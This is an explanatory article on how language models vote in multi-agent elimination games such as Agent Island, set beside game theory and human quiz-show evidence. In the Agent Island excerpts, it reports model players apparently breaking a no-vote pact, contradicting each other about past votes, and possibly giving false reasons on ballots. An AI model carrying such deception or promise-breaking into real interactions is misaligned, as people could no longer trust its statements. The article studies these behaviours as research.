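# Strategic Voting and Threat Elimination in Language-Model Elimination Games

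## What an elimination game is and how language models play one

In an elimination game, the remaining players vote one player out each round until a winner or a small final group is left. The best-known example is the American television show Survivor, whose contestants bargain in public and in private, regularly vote somebody off, and at the end ask people they voted off to choose the winner. Researchers now run such games with language models (computer programs that read text and write replies) as all the players. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026. Each model reads the rules, exchanges messages with the other models, and votes by writing a player's name. Ordinary software, called the game engine, counts the votes and removes a player.

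The pattern varies little between versions. In each round, the players talk and then each casts a ballot, a single vote that normally names the player to remove. Ballots are usually secret, and the player named on the most ballots leaves. The finalists, the players who survive every elimination round, then face a final decision. In many versions, the eliminated players return as a jury and vote for which finalist wins. The jury creates the game's particular difficulty, because a finalist may need the votes of players it helped eliminate.

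### Three test beds

Most of the evidence about language models comes from three sets of games. One is the Elimination Game, which appeared in early 2025. By 12 April, the blog post *A Game of Bots* (2025) had compared it to language models playing Survivor. Lech Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* sets out the rules. Eight models play under the labels P1 to P8. Each round opens with a short public statement from every player. The players then rank each other as partners for private talk, form pairs, and exchange private messages in three steps, each with a tighter word limit than the last. A secret elimination vote follows, with further steps to break ties. When two players remain, both make a closing statement, and the six eliminated players vote for the finalist who should lose. Mazur also ran a version with public statements only.

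*Agent Island* (Murphy, May 2026) describes a game in which seven different models play under meaningless four-letter names such as PXBB. The engine picks the models at random from a larger pool. Each round starts with "sidebars", in which each player, in random order, picks one other player for a private conversation. Each player then tells the whole group why it should survive, and the players vote. After five elimination rounds, two finalists face a jury of five, and in this game each juror names the finalist who should win. Murphy published the logs of 999 games with 49 different models.

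Agent Island reverses the order of conversation in Mazur's Elimination Game. In the Elimination Game, players talk privately last, just before they vote, and can agree then on whom to eliminate. Players in Agent Island make private deals before they hear the public speeches, which affects what they can agree on.

Later the same year, *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) brought together 22 social games for language models, including two elimination games. Each begins with six different models and eliminates players until three are left. Survivor follows the format of the television show, with a jury choosing among the three finalists. Because only three players have been eliminated by then, the jury has at most three members. Dead Last, adapted from a commercial game, has no jury. The three survivors each propose a way to divide 100 points, and they receive the points only if all three proposals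 match. In Dead Last, a player is eliminated only when more than half the players agree on a name.

*Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, a University of Pennsylvania project by Thudium, Cimini and colleagues, came before all of these. It had GPT-4 play eight characters with written personalities on a simulated island. The first six characters to leave chose between the last two.

### One round, as a model meets it

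A model learns about the game only through a text prompt, which the engine sends whenever the model has to act. He and colleagues print the template they use. It opens with an instruction to imagine playing as a named person (Stephen in their example). It then gives the rules, the player's goal, any secret information that comes with the role, the messages the player has been able to see so far, the types of action currently available, and the format for the answer. The model must reply in JSON, a strict notation for labelled data, stating the type of action and its content. If the engine cannot read the reply, it treats the turn as no action.

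This text includes the player's aim, which matters when someone describes a model as wanting to win. Murphy points out that the models receive no explicit reward for winning Agent Island and could behave differently in a setting with higher stakes.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a complete prompt for a related game. Every round, each player must name one other active player to remove. It answers in three labelled lines: its vote, the players it wants to contact, and a message that those players receive in the next round. The players win together if they shrink the group far enough before time runs out. Each model still produces much the same output as in a game between rivals, a vote and a message to other players.

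Murphy's long excerpts from a real game show how talk feeds into the vote. In the first round, ZJLW privately proposed to XTFR that they protect each other and target the same player. XTFR was willing but had no target in mind, because nobody had given a pitch yet. They agreed not to vote against each other that round and to both vote against whoever gave the weakest pitch. The first agreement is a no-vote pact, in which two players promise not to vote against each other but remain free to vote against anyone else. Players who repeatedly make and keep agreements like the second form a voting bloc, a group whose members vote against the same target by agreement rather than by coincidence.

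By the third round, five players were left, and several had pacts with more than one other player. PXBB acknowledged this in its pitch but said these were only "guardrail" agreements and did not amount to a bloc. QSZX replied in its pitch that PXBB and XTFR were using nearly the same phrases about what deserved a vote, and argued that they must be coordinating.

The players then voted. In Agent Island, each player submits a name and a written reason, and the other players see neither. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW all named QSZX, writing that it had talked about alliances instead of substance. QSZX named XTFR. FDDZ, an ally of QSZX since the first round, considered three targets and chose ZJLW, which it believed was holding the opposing bloc together. FDDZ was voting against a threat, which in these games means a player whose survival lowers the voter's own chance of winning. FDDZ considered ZJLW dangerous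 because of its allies, not because it seemed an especially strong player. A player with different allies could have seen ZJLW as useful.

QSZX was eliminated with three votes against it, including one from PXBB. According to QSZX, the two had agreed that round not to vote against each other. If that is right, PXBB's vote was a betrayal, meaning a vote against a player whom the voter had promised to spare. It is hard to be sure, because some of PXBB's other pacts were to lapse if the partner became evasive or disruptive, and the excerpts do not include the conversation in which it made this one.

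The players had even less information. After a vote, the engine announces who is out but keeps the ballots private, so players have to rely on what the others say about how they voted. FDDZ believed that ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB had cast the three ballots that QSZX received in round two. But ZJLW had just told the group that it voted against HQKM in that round. One of the two was wrong or lying, and the players had no sure way to find out which.

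The written reasons are very useful to researchers, who can read each ballot alongside the model's explanation for it. But the model may not give its real reason for a vote. For example, three players who had coordinated would have good cause to give a more respectable explanation than their agreement.

At the end of each round of Agent Island, every player, including those already eliminated, updates its memory of the game so far, and the jurors later vote based on what they kept. Players probably have to condense the record, because the full log of this one game runs to about 221,000 characters. In the Elimination Game, as Mazur describes it, a model can see the public history and the logs of its own private chats. In the test bed from He and colleagues, each player gets the log of messages it was entitled to see. Their template also has a slot for strategy notes from earlier games, but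 the slot is empty in ordinary play, so a model starts each new game with no lessons from the previous one. Players in all three test beds go by neutral labels or invented names, so a model has to judge how dangerous its rivals are from what they do during the game.

### How these games differ from hidden-role games

Werewolf, Mafia and The Traitors also have rounds of talk, a vote and a removal, but they add a secret team. Researchers have tested language models on these games extensively. In *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), a version built for language models, three of the ten players are traitors. They know who the other traitors are, while the seven "faithful" players know only how many there are. At night the traitors jointly remove one of the faithful. By day everyone talks and votes for the player they suspect of being a traitor. The faithful win once every traitor is gone, and the traitors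 win once they are at least as numerous as the faithful. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) also alternates day and night, with two Mafia members among ten players.

In such a game, a ballot from the uninformed majority is a guess about a fact, so it is either right or wrong. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), which uses a nine-player version of Werewolf, notes that observers may be able to judge the quality of a decision only after the hidden roles are revealed. He and colleagues judge votes against the true roles, counting a villager's ballot as correct if it names a living werewolf. They put Survivor and Dead Last in a separate family of games, in which no player holds any private information at the start.

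An elimination game has no such answer key. The three players who voted out QSZX judged that it was troublesome, likely to target them, or simply the easiest name to agree on. QSZX was not a secret traitor for them to uncover, and other players could reasonably have judged differently, as FDDZ did.

In a game with a single winner, every ally is also a competitor, and an ally who plays well becomes harder to beat each round. In the hidden-role games of He and colleagues, by contrast, a team shares one score, so a clever fellow villager is an advantage throughout the game. Players do form secret groups in elimination games, and QSZX searched its rivals' speeches for matching phrases, much as a Werewolf player might. But unlike teammates in Werewolf, the members of such a group chose it themselves and can leave it at the next vote.

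No hidden fact settles whether a ballot was good, so it has to be judged against theory and the record of human contestants, who have faced the same choice on television for decades. The theoretical question is when a player who wants to win does best by voting out the strongest rival and when it is better to keep that rival around. For language models, the questions are whether they target the strongest player and how they decide who that is. It also matters whether players can get enough ballots onto one name and whether they vote as they said they would, particularly once only a few are left and the members of a bloc have mostly each other to vote against. A jury may change the answers, since the player who is hardest to vote out may not be the one the jurors would reward.

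All of this depends partly on the game's rules and on how researchers count betrayals. A researcher who counts every vote against a private conversation partner will find more betrayals than one who counts only broken promises. PXBB's vote against QSZX could be counted either way, depending on the definition.

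## When voting out the strongest player is the right move

In Agent Island, FDDZ considered three targets and chose ZJLW, a vote that could have been sincere or strategic. A sincere voter votes against the player it would most like gone, without regard to later rounds. A strategic voter chooses its vote for the effect on its own chance of winning, given how the others will vote now and later. In an ordinary election, that typically means backing a second favourite who has a better chance. In an elimination game, votes count against players, so a strategic voter may spare the rival it would least like to face and vote against a weaker one.

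The two ballots often name the same player. Finding out when they differ requires backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first. A player works out what everybody would do in the final decision, takes that as given, and then moves back one round to see which choice leads to the best ending. Kilgour and Brams (1996), in *Backward Induction is not Robust*, call the method a cornerstone of game theory, although their paper is about how easily its answers change.

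### Four players and two votes

Suppose A, B, C and D are the last four players. They will vote out two players, one at a time, and a jury will then choose the winner from the remaining two. Each player's chance of winning each possible final is as follows.

| Finalist | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 |
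| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |

A is the strongest, followed by B, C and D. For simplicity, assume that everybody knows these numbers, nobody can make a binding promise, the jury votes on strength alone, and each player cares only about winning.

Backward induction starts with three players left. Suppose they are A, B and D. B would beat D 70% of the time but A only 40% of the time, so B votes against A. D has a 30% chance against B and a 20% chance against A, so D also votes against A. A would rather face D than B, so A votes against B, but is eliminated by two votes to one. The other trios work the same way. Each player wants to face the weaker of the two possible opponents, so the two weaker players vote against the strongest. No later vote remains, so the sincere vote and the strategic vote are the same with three players left.

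Now go back to four. Whoever leaves first determines who leaves next, and so determines the final.

| Leaves with four left | Leaves with three left | Final | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C against D | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | A | C against D | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | A | B against D | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | A | B against C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

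B would least like to meet A in the final, so a sincere B votes against A. But once A is gone, B is the strongest player left, and C and D vote B out. If C goes instead, the others vote A out next, and B meets D in the final with a 70% chance of winning. A is B's shield, a stronger player whom a voter keeps in the game because others will target that player first. With four players left, A's survival raises B's chance of winning, so the threat to B is C rather than A.

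It makes no difference to C and D which of the top two leaves now, because the other one leaves next. A would beat anyone in a jury vote but is always eliminated before it. C wins 60% of the time and D wins 40%, whichever of the top two leaves first.

The table shows what each player wants, but that doesn't determine who leaves. C and D have two ballots between them, but they need to vote for the same player, and their payoffs don't settle which one. Suppose C votes for A and D votes for B. If A joins B in voting against C, then C leaves with two votes, and C's 60% chance of winning drops to zero. If C and D do agree on a name, A's help can only get B a two–two tie. A loses in every row, so A has no stake in the outcome and could just as well join C and D in voting out B.

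### What changes when the assumptions fail

In a real game, players have to guess at each other's strength. Suppose C has left and A, B and D remain. A and B vote against each other, so D's vote decides. D wants to keep the weaker of the two but gets their order wrong with probability *e*. B then survives with probability 1 − *e* and wins the game with probability 0.7(1 − *e*). If A had left instead of C, B and C would vote against each other, and D would again decide. B would survive only if D mistook C for the stronger player. If D is equally error-prone about that pair, B would win with probability 0.7*e*. Keeping A is therefore better for B whenever *e* is below one half, which means D only has to judge strength better than chance.

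Uncertainty also gives A a chance of winning when A, B and D are left. A now wins with probability 0.8*e*, because D sometimes removes B by mistake. A and B therefore each gain by persuading D that the other is more dangerous, for example in public speeches.

Binding promises would change more. Without them, B cannot get A's help by promising to take A to the final. With A, B and D left, B would win 70% of the time by voting A out and only 40% by keeping the promise, and A can work this out. A's promise to B would be no more credible, since A would also rather face D. It seems realistic to assume that players in games of this kind cannot bind themselves. Crooked Timber's *Changing the Rules of Survivor* (2005) describes the television show as a matter of making and breaking alliances.

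If promises were binding, each player would look for the weakest available partner to take to the final. C and D would pair off, because D is the weakest opponent for C, and D's chance is 40% against C but only 30% against B and 20% against A. That leaves A and B with each other, and the vote is tied at two against two. If a fair coin breaks the tie, the pair that wins the toss removes its remaining opponent at the next vote and goes to the final. Before the toss, A and C each have a 30% chance of winning the game, and B and D each have 20%. A gains the most from enforcement, up from zero, while C and D lose half of their chances and never needed enforcement, because each already wanted the other as an opponent.

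If jurors vote on more than strength, B's best target can change. Suppose C resents B's vote, and this lowers B's chance against D from 70% to below 60%. B would then do better to remove D and face C, provided D bears no similar grudge. No such grudge would make removing A worthwhile, because B would still have no chance of winning.

Richard Hatch, who won the first American season of Survivor, faced a related problem when three contestants were left. The winner of the last challenge would in effect choose the other finalist, and Hatch had an agreement with Rudy Boesch, who was likely to beat him before the jury. Had Hatch won the challenge, he would have had to break the agreement or take Boesch to the final, so he dropped out. Kelly Wiglesworth won and eliminated Boesch, Hatch's strongest rival, and Hatch then beat her by four jury votes to three. *Law and Economics of Survivor*, an essay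 on that season, compares play on the show with three fairly simple rational-choice games and concludes that the theory fits the play well.

The example also assumes that everyone can reason ahead, and people often fail to, even for large prizes. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2026) examines this using more than 40 years of the American game show The Price Is Right, in which contestants play a sequential game with no hidden information. But C and D might do better with less foresight. If each votes against the player it would least like to face, both vote against A, and they have coordinated without communicating. Short-sightedness hurts B, who also votes against A. A leaves by three votes to one, and C and D remove B in the next round.

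Finally, B needs a shield only because another vote is coming. In the version of Survivor that He and colleagues built, three finalists face the jury, so the last vote happens with four players left. If A would also be B's hardest opponent in a three-way final, B should vote A out then. This is the opposite of the earlier advice, even though the players and their strengths are the same, because B has no later vote to survive.

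### The truel, where the best shot may do worst

The idea that strength can be a handicap is older than these games. A truel is a duel with three people, each trying to be the last one standing. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses a version in which a randomly picked survivor chooses an opponent and shoots, hitting with a fixed probability called marksmanship. This repeats until one player is left. In their example, the players have marksmanships of 1, 0.8 and 0.5.

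When players choose targets at random, each player's chance of winning is proportional to its marksmanship. When they choose well, each aims at the stronger of its two opponents. Amengual and Toral show that this is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The worst shot then becomes the most likely to win, and the best shot the least likely.

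| Marksmanship | Chance of winning with random targets | Chance of winning when all aim at the stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.435 | 0.290 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 0.348 |
| 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.362 |

The players with marksmanships of 0.8 and 0.5 both aim at the best shot, who aims at the second-best. The second-best player is therefore the first one hit with probability 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.435. The best shot then duels the weakest player and wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, so the best shot's overall chance of winning is about 0.290. The weakest player always reaches the duel because nobody aims at it while three are standing.

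Aiming at the stronger opponent makes sense because a hit leaves the shooter with an easier duel, and if the shot misses, the choice of target makes no difference. The same logic applies to the vote with three players left in the worked example, which is the stage of an elimination game that the truel matches best. The truel does not establish that players should target the strongest when four or more remain. Amengual and Toral simulated larger contests, in which the best shots tended to be eliminated first and their prospects worsened as the number of players grew. But every player in those simulations aimed at the strongest opponent, so no player in B's position could try to preserve a shield.

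The result holds in other versions too. In *The simultaneous truel* (Kilgour, 1971), all three players fire at once, and in many cases the only equilibrium gives the poorest marksman the best chance of survival. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises a 1997 article in which Kilgour and Brams surveyed many variants. They counted the weakness of the best marksman and the fragility of pacts among the robust findings, but warned that small changes in the rules can greatly change the best way to play.

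One such rule is whether a player may deliberately miss. *Truel in the Sun* has a puzzle in which Arnold hits 30% of the time, Bert always hits, and Charlie hits half the time. They fire in that order. Arnold's best move is to shoot into the air. Bert then shoots Charlie, who is more dangerous to him than Arnold, and Arnold gets one shot at Bert, with a 30% chance of winning. If Arnold aims at Bert straight away, his chance falls to about 28%, because a hit would give Charlie the first shot in the duel that follows. A voter in Agent Island has to name someone, so they can't deliberately miss. The nearest equivalent is to vote against a player nobody else is naming.

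The number of rounds can matter just as much. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, discuss players who never miss, fire in a fixed order, and each want one opponent dead more than the other. If the first player's preferred target is the second, the second's is the third, and the third's is the first, the third player is the sole survivor when the number of rounds is even. When it is odd and greater than one, the first player survives. Kilgour and Brams use truels to make the general point that the answer from backward induction can flip with the number of rounds, and that uncertainty about when the game ends can change it again.

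The weakest player's advantage also has limits. Amengual and Toral found that a best player who never misses is still the favourite over the largest range of accuracies for the other two. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* constructs an equilibrium in which the strongest player survives most often. The two stronger players in effect collude without an agreement by declining to shoot. This forces the weakest to shoot at one of them, since everyone gets nothing if all three abstain in a row. The strategy works only if both stronger players act before the weakest, and the familiar equilibrium in which they shoot at each other also exists. Survival of the weakest therefore seems to be common but not guaranteed.

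In a truel, a player can remove an opponent alone, and a better shot is more dangerous from the start. In an elimination game, removing someone normally takes several ballots, and the strongest player's ballot counts the same as anyone else's. In the worked example, A's strength doesn't help until the final. A player who leaves an elimination game may also return as a juror, unlike a dead truelist.

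### Which groups can hold together

Removing a player takes several votes, so players need partners, who may later turn on them. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies this problem for groups such as juntas. Each member has some power, and any subgroup with more than half of the total can throw out the rest. Those who remain share the benefits, so each would like the group to be small, and nobody can make a binding promise not to throw out more members later. A group is self-enforcing if every subgroup strong enough to take over would itself be vulnerable to another takeover.

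Acemoglu and colleagues found that groups of three can be self-enforcing under majority rule, while groups of two generally cannot. Suppose the members have nearly, but not exactly, equal power. In a pair, the slightly stronger member has more than half the power and can remove the other. In a group of three, any two members could remove the third, but the weaker of the two would be removed next and so refuses to take part.

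The same argument gives the larger stable sizes. A group of four is unstable because three of its members can remove the fourth and then be safe together. Groups of five and six are unstable for the same reason, since even in a group of six the three strongest members have slightly more than half the power. A group of seven is stable because three members are too few to take over, and any four, five or six who did would form an unstable group. Groups of eight to fourteen can shrink to seven, so the next stable size is fifteen. Each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, because that is the smallest group in which the previous stable size is too few for a majority.

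When players have unequal power, the others may remove the strongest. If four players have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, the first three hold 12 of the total 22, enough to remove the fourth. They can also trust each other, for the same reason that any group of three holds together. None of them has reason to side with the strongest player, whose 10 outweighs any two of the others. Acemoglu and colleagues set out general conditions under which the ruling group excludes its most powerful members. As in the truel, being the strongest can make a player a target, but here the weaker players must be able to rely on one another afterwards.

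These sizes do not carry over directly to an elimination game, because a junta of three can stop removing people, while the rules of an elimination game require someone to leave each round. The last three players must therefore vote against one of their own. In the worked example, A gains nothing by helping B and C remove D, because A is the strongest of the three and will be voted out next. A therefore has reason to leave the bloc before B and C turn on A.

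Pairs, however, do better than they would in a junta. Voting stops when two finalists remain, so neither can throw the other out, and the jury chooses the winner. C and D can cooperate all the way to the final because each prefers the other as an opponent. A and B cannot, because both would abandon the partnership with three players left. How long a voting bloc lasts therefore depends on how many places remain and whom each member would like to face, as well as on the bloc's size.

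### The case for removing the strongest rival

People who follow these games often take it as obvious that a rational player removes the strongest rival. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A player can tell which rival is the strongest.
2. A ballot against that rival makes the rival more likely to leave.
3. The voter loses nothing by casting it.
4. With the rival gone, the voter is more likely to win.

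Players often cannot tell who is strongest. The models can judge each other only by their conduct, and a strong player has reason to look ordinary. Strength can also mean either skill at gathering votes or skill at winning over a jury. Still, a rough ranking can be enough for a voter. In the worked example, with A, B and D left, D has a 20% chance of beating A and a 30% chance of beating B, so voting out B instead of A lowers D's chance by only 10 percentage points. The mistake hurts B more, because B loses a 70% chance of winning. A voter with so little at stake may not look very carefully, so a player who only seems strong may be in almost as much danger as one who is.

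A correct ranking of the players is of little use to a voter who acts on it alone. If four of the seven players in the first round of Agent Island have settled on a name, the other three ballots change nothing. The players can therefore settle on a poor target even if each would prefer a different one, because no player can get their preferred target eliminated by switching alone. *Selecting the Condorcet Winner* finds the same problem in ordinary elections, where plurality voting among strategic voters can have several equilibria. A voter may do better to join an achievable majority against the second-strongest rival than to cast the only ballot against the strongest. The "weakest pitch" rule that ZJLW and XTFR adopted made it easy to agree on a name, but it was a poor way to find the most dangerous opponent.

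*Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting* (Bag, Sabourian and Winter, 2005) shows that when an election drops one candidate per round, strategic voters will choose the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat each of the others one to one, if there is one. Single-round rules may fail to do so. This result does not establish that elimination games favour the strongest player. The published version, *Multi-stage voting, sequential elimination and Condorcet consistency* (Bag, Sabourian and Winter, 2009), makes an exception for negative voting, in which ballots count against candidates, as they do in elimination games. The voters in these games are also the candidates, and each wants to win. If player A would beat any other finalist in front of the jury, B, C and D have no reason to let A get there.

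A player who votes against the strongest player may also lose an ally. A strong player can bring votes to a partner's defence, so a player in danger has a good reason to tolerate a strong ally. In the worked example, when promises are binding, B's partnership with A raises B's chance of winning from zero to 20%. Without enforcement, the protection lasts only as long as it suits both players. A would protect B from C and D for one more round and then vote against B, because D is an easier opponent. The ally must also have enough votes to help. One extra vote can force a tie when four players remain, but it may make no difference when there are eight.

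The most serious objection to the last premise is that a stronger player can shield weaker ones by drawing votes. This holds even if everyone knows the exact strengths and votes as agreed. In the example, removing A takes away B's hardest opponent but leaves B with no chance of winning, because B becomes the next target. C and D can remove A without harm because B still shields them. Players just below the top therefore have the most to lose from removing the strongest rival.

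Even for them, a shield is useful only if another vote is still to come and they can remove the shield in time. B's plan fails if A persuades D that B is the greater danger, or if D has promised A a place in the final and keeps its word. With more players left, B would have to protect A for several rounds from everyone who wanted A out, then still get enough votes to remove A at the last elimination vote. In Agent Island and Mazur's Elimination Game, that vote comes with three players left. The
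 case for removing the strongest rival is strongest then, provided the jury rewards strength. Before then, a voter also has to consider whom the others will try to vote out next.

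## Whom human contestants vote out

In theory, when three players are left and the final decision rewards strength, the two weaker ones should vote out the strongest. Human contestants have faced this vote many times on The Weakest Link, a quiz show that began on British television in 2000 and soon spread to other countries. They answer general-knowledge questions in front of one another and then vote somebody off. Economists can therefore measure strength from the same right and wrong answers that the voters heard, whereas Survivor produces no comparable score.

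### A shared prize with one winner

The French version starts with nine contestants. In each of seven rounds, they take turns answering questions, which adds money to a common pot, and then vote out one player. The last two play another round at triple value and then compete in a quiz of five questions each. The winner takes the pot, and the others get nothing.

Weak players cost the group money because the pot grows through chains of correct answers. In the French show, one correct answer was worth 300 francs, but four in a row were worth 3,000. A contestant can secure the money by saying "bank" before hearing the next question, but a wrong answer wipes out whatever is unbanked. If the second of four answers is wrong and nobody has banked, the two correct answers that follow are worth only 750 francs, a quarter of what four in a row would have earned.

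By the last vote, every player should want a weak opponent in the final, whatever they wanted in the first round, because most of the money is already in the pot. Février and Linnemer (2002), in *Strengths of the “Weakest Link”?*, estimated that the pot then held about 8.5 times what a strong and a weak finalist could together expect to add. They put a weak finalist's chance of beating a strong one at about 14%. If the mixed pair's expected addition is one unit, two weak finalists would add 0.55 units, and each could expect to win half of 9 units, or 4.5. A weak finalist facing a strong one could expect only 14% of 9.45 units, or 1.3. A strong finalist could expect 8.1 units against a weak opponent but 5.4 against a strong one, even though two strong finalists would build a bigger pot. Both kinds of player would still prefer a weak opponent if weak players won 40% of mixed finals.

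### The strongest player usually stays

Février and Linnemer watched all 36 shows broadcast in France in the summer of 2001, in which winners won about 29,000 francs (roughly €4,500) on average. They measured a player's strength by the share of correct answers in the round just played. Their counts are easiest to interpret when compared with the chance rate, which is how often any one player would leave if everyone voted at random among the legal targets.

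| Players left | Shows in which the strongest left | Shows in which the weakest left | Chance rate for any one player, in 36 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 24 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 21 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 21 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 21 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 23 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 21 | 12.0 |

Strong players were voted out more often as the game went on, but much of that increase came from having fewer players to vote against. Even with three players left, the strongest was voted out in only five shows, compared with the twelve expected from random voting. In two of those five, all three players had answered equally well. The weakest player was voted out in 21 shows. The theory predicts nearly the opposite for the last vote.

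American contestants behaved similarly. Antonovics, Arcidiacono and Walsh (2005), in *Games and Discrimination*, recorded 75 episodes of a daily version with six players and 28 of a weekly version with eight players and larger prizes. In the first round of the daily show, contestants voted out the weakest player more than half the time and the strongest only 4% of the time. Random voting would have eliminated each about 17% of the time. A player's accuracy mattered less in later rounds, but the strongest player was never more likely to be voted out than the weakest.

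That result bears on a dispute with Steven Levitt, who studied the same show at the same time. According to Antonovics and colleagues, Levitt's method assumed that contestants first want to remove weak players and later strong ones. They doubted that the incentive ever reverses, because the two finalists still add to the pot together before they compete. The French estimates suggest that this last contribution was too small to matter much, so in France the incentive probably did reverse before the last vote, even though the votes did not.

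The best evidence that contestants change how they vote during a game comes from Britain. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy (2009), in *Coordination, Focal Points and Voting in Strategic Situations*, transcribed 100 BBC episodes from 2005, with 900 contestants and 4,200 votes. They ranked players by their accuracy over the whole game so far, giving more weight to the later, harder rounds. They then counted the votes in which one player received at least three more ballots than anyone else, so that no single voter could have changed the result. In the first round, 73 episodes had such a vote, and the target was the lowest-ranked player in 66 of them. In the fifth round, 19 episodes had one, and the target was the lowest-ranked player in 12. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy conclude that contestants begin by agreeing on the weakest player and end by playing mixed strategies, choosing their targets partly at random.

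Some of this decline comes from the test itself. In the first round, with nine players, five ballots against one person and two against another are enough for a three-vote lead. By the fifth round only five players remain, and because contestants do not vote against themselves, a three-vote lead requires all four of a player's opponents to vote against that player. The share of these votes aimed at the weakest player also fell, from 90% to 63%, which is harder to explain this way, though it rests on only 19 episodes. That fall shows contestants agreeing less often on the weakest player, but it doesn't show them turning on the strongest.

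Pogrebna and Blavatskyy also used the prizes that players of each rank actually won to work out what each of the last three players stood to gain from each possible elimination. The strongest player did slightly better if the second-strongest was eliminated, and the other two did better if the strongest was eliminated. These are the preferences of A, B and D in the worked example. But for all three players, the better outcome was worth less than twice as much as the worse one, so a voter who chose badly still had a reasonable prospect of winning something.

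Whether contestants appear to vote out strong players depends on which rounds are used to measure strength. Février and Linnemer found that, with one exception, only accuracy in the current round affected who left, which they call short-sighted. As a result, the player who left at the last vote had, on average, done better in the first six rounds than the eventual runner-up. The others had removed someone who had just had a bad round, though a viewer who remembered the earlier rounds might think they had removed a threat. American voters may have looked further back, since Antonovics and colleagues found that by the third vote, women also took rivals' earlier accuracy into account.

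Contestants also made poor choices in simpler decisions, such as when to bank. Haan, Riyanto and colleagues (2002) analysed 13,380 questions from 77 BBC episodes and found that a crude rule for banking would have done better than the contestants. Banking is a fairer test of calculation than voting because the best choice depends much less on guessing what other people will do.

### Why weak contestants spare a strong one

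Two weak players can be sure of removing a strong one only if both vote against that player, and contestants on the show cannot confer before they vote. Février and Linnemer argue that this makes the attempt risky, for two reasons. First, players learn little about a rival's ability from a few answers. In the paper's simplified game, which has one question per player, a rival has a 52% chance of being weak after a wrong answer and a 38% chance after a correct one. Second, if the vote is tied, the "strongest link", the player with the best score in that round, decides which of the tied players leaves.

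Suppose A has just answered well, while B and C have answered badly. B values a final against C at 10 and a final against A at 9. The gap is small because the answers reveal little. C likewise values a final against B at 10 and a final against A at 9. A votes against B or C at random. If each player receives one vote, A breaks the tie by removing whoever voted against A. The table shows B's expected payoff under this rule and under a random draw, which Agent Island's engine uses to settle ties.

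| B votes against | C votes against | B's payoff if A breaks ties | B's payoff if a random draw breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 10 |
| A | B | 0 | 3.2 |
| C | A | 9 | 7.7 |
| C | B | 4.5 | 4.5 |

B and C do best if both vote against A, but if only one of them does, the show's rule makes that player certain to leave. If *p* is the probability that C votes against A, B can expect 10*p* from voting against A and 9*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*) from voting against C. Voting against A is therefore better only if *p* is above 0.82. In Février and Linnemer's model, this threshold is never below 60% whenever contestants can settle on voting out the weaker players, and it approaches 100% as the rivals look more alike.

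With a random draw, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 0.36. The strongest link's casting vote therefore protects the player the others should want to remove. Quiz contestants' reluctance to attack a strong rival may be weak evidence of what people would do under the rules of Agent Island.

Talking before the vote might not help as much as one would expect. Février and Linnemer cite an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about promises in games of this type. However B intends to vote, B is better off if C votes against A, because B's payoff rises from 0 to 10 in one case and from 4.5 to 9 in the other. B would therefore urge C to vote against A either way, so C learns nothing from this about B's own vote. Laboratory experiments by Clark, Kay and Sefton support Aumann's point. Language models can talk privately before they vote, but two that agree to remove the strongest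 player could still have reason to doubt each other.

The show also makes the weakest player a focal point, a choice that people make because they expect others to make it too. The show's title points to the weakest player, and before each vote the host asks who is "not up to the standard" of the others. Afterwards she mocks contestants who could not answer easy questions and, if the weakest player has survived, presses voters to explain themselves. The "weakest pitch" rule of ZJLW and XTFR in Agent Island was the same kind of focal point.

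Another reason contestants may be better off sparing strong players in general is that nobody would want to look good if everyone expected the group to vote out its best players. Février and Linnemer show that the game has an equilibrium in which all the players deliberately answer wrongly and the pot stays empty. To see whether contestants were hiding their ability, they compared the last round before a vote with the round after the final vote, when finalists no longer have any reason to hold back. Accuracy would have risen if contestants had been holding back, but it fell from 68% to about 55%, mostly because the eventual losers did worse. The contestants seem to have been answering as well as they could.

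### When voters go by sex or race

A ballot against a strong rival may have nothing to do with strength. Antonovics and colleagues set out how a voter might judge a rival after one round:

estimated ability = *s* × observed performance + (1 − *s*) × the average expected of the rival's group

The weight *s* is the variance of ability within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck. When luck plays a large part, *s* is small and the voter relies more on the group average. Voters can therefore treat two groups differently because they have the averages wrong, or because they trust performance more for one group than for the other. Both are errors about ability, and a voter who makes them may still be trying to remove the right person. Dislike changes the vote without changing the voter's estimate of ability.

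In the first round, women on the American show voted against men more often than against women who had performed equally well. Antonovics and colleagues estimate that in a daily show with three men and three women, all white and with identical scores, a woman would have a 23.3% chance of voting against any given man and a 15.1% chance of voting against any given other woman. They also estimate that a man had to answer about 16 percentage points more of his questions correctly than a woman did to be equally safe from another woman's vote. Men showed no such bias against women in that round, and white contestants showed none against black contestants.

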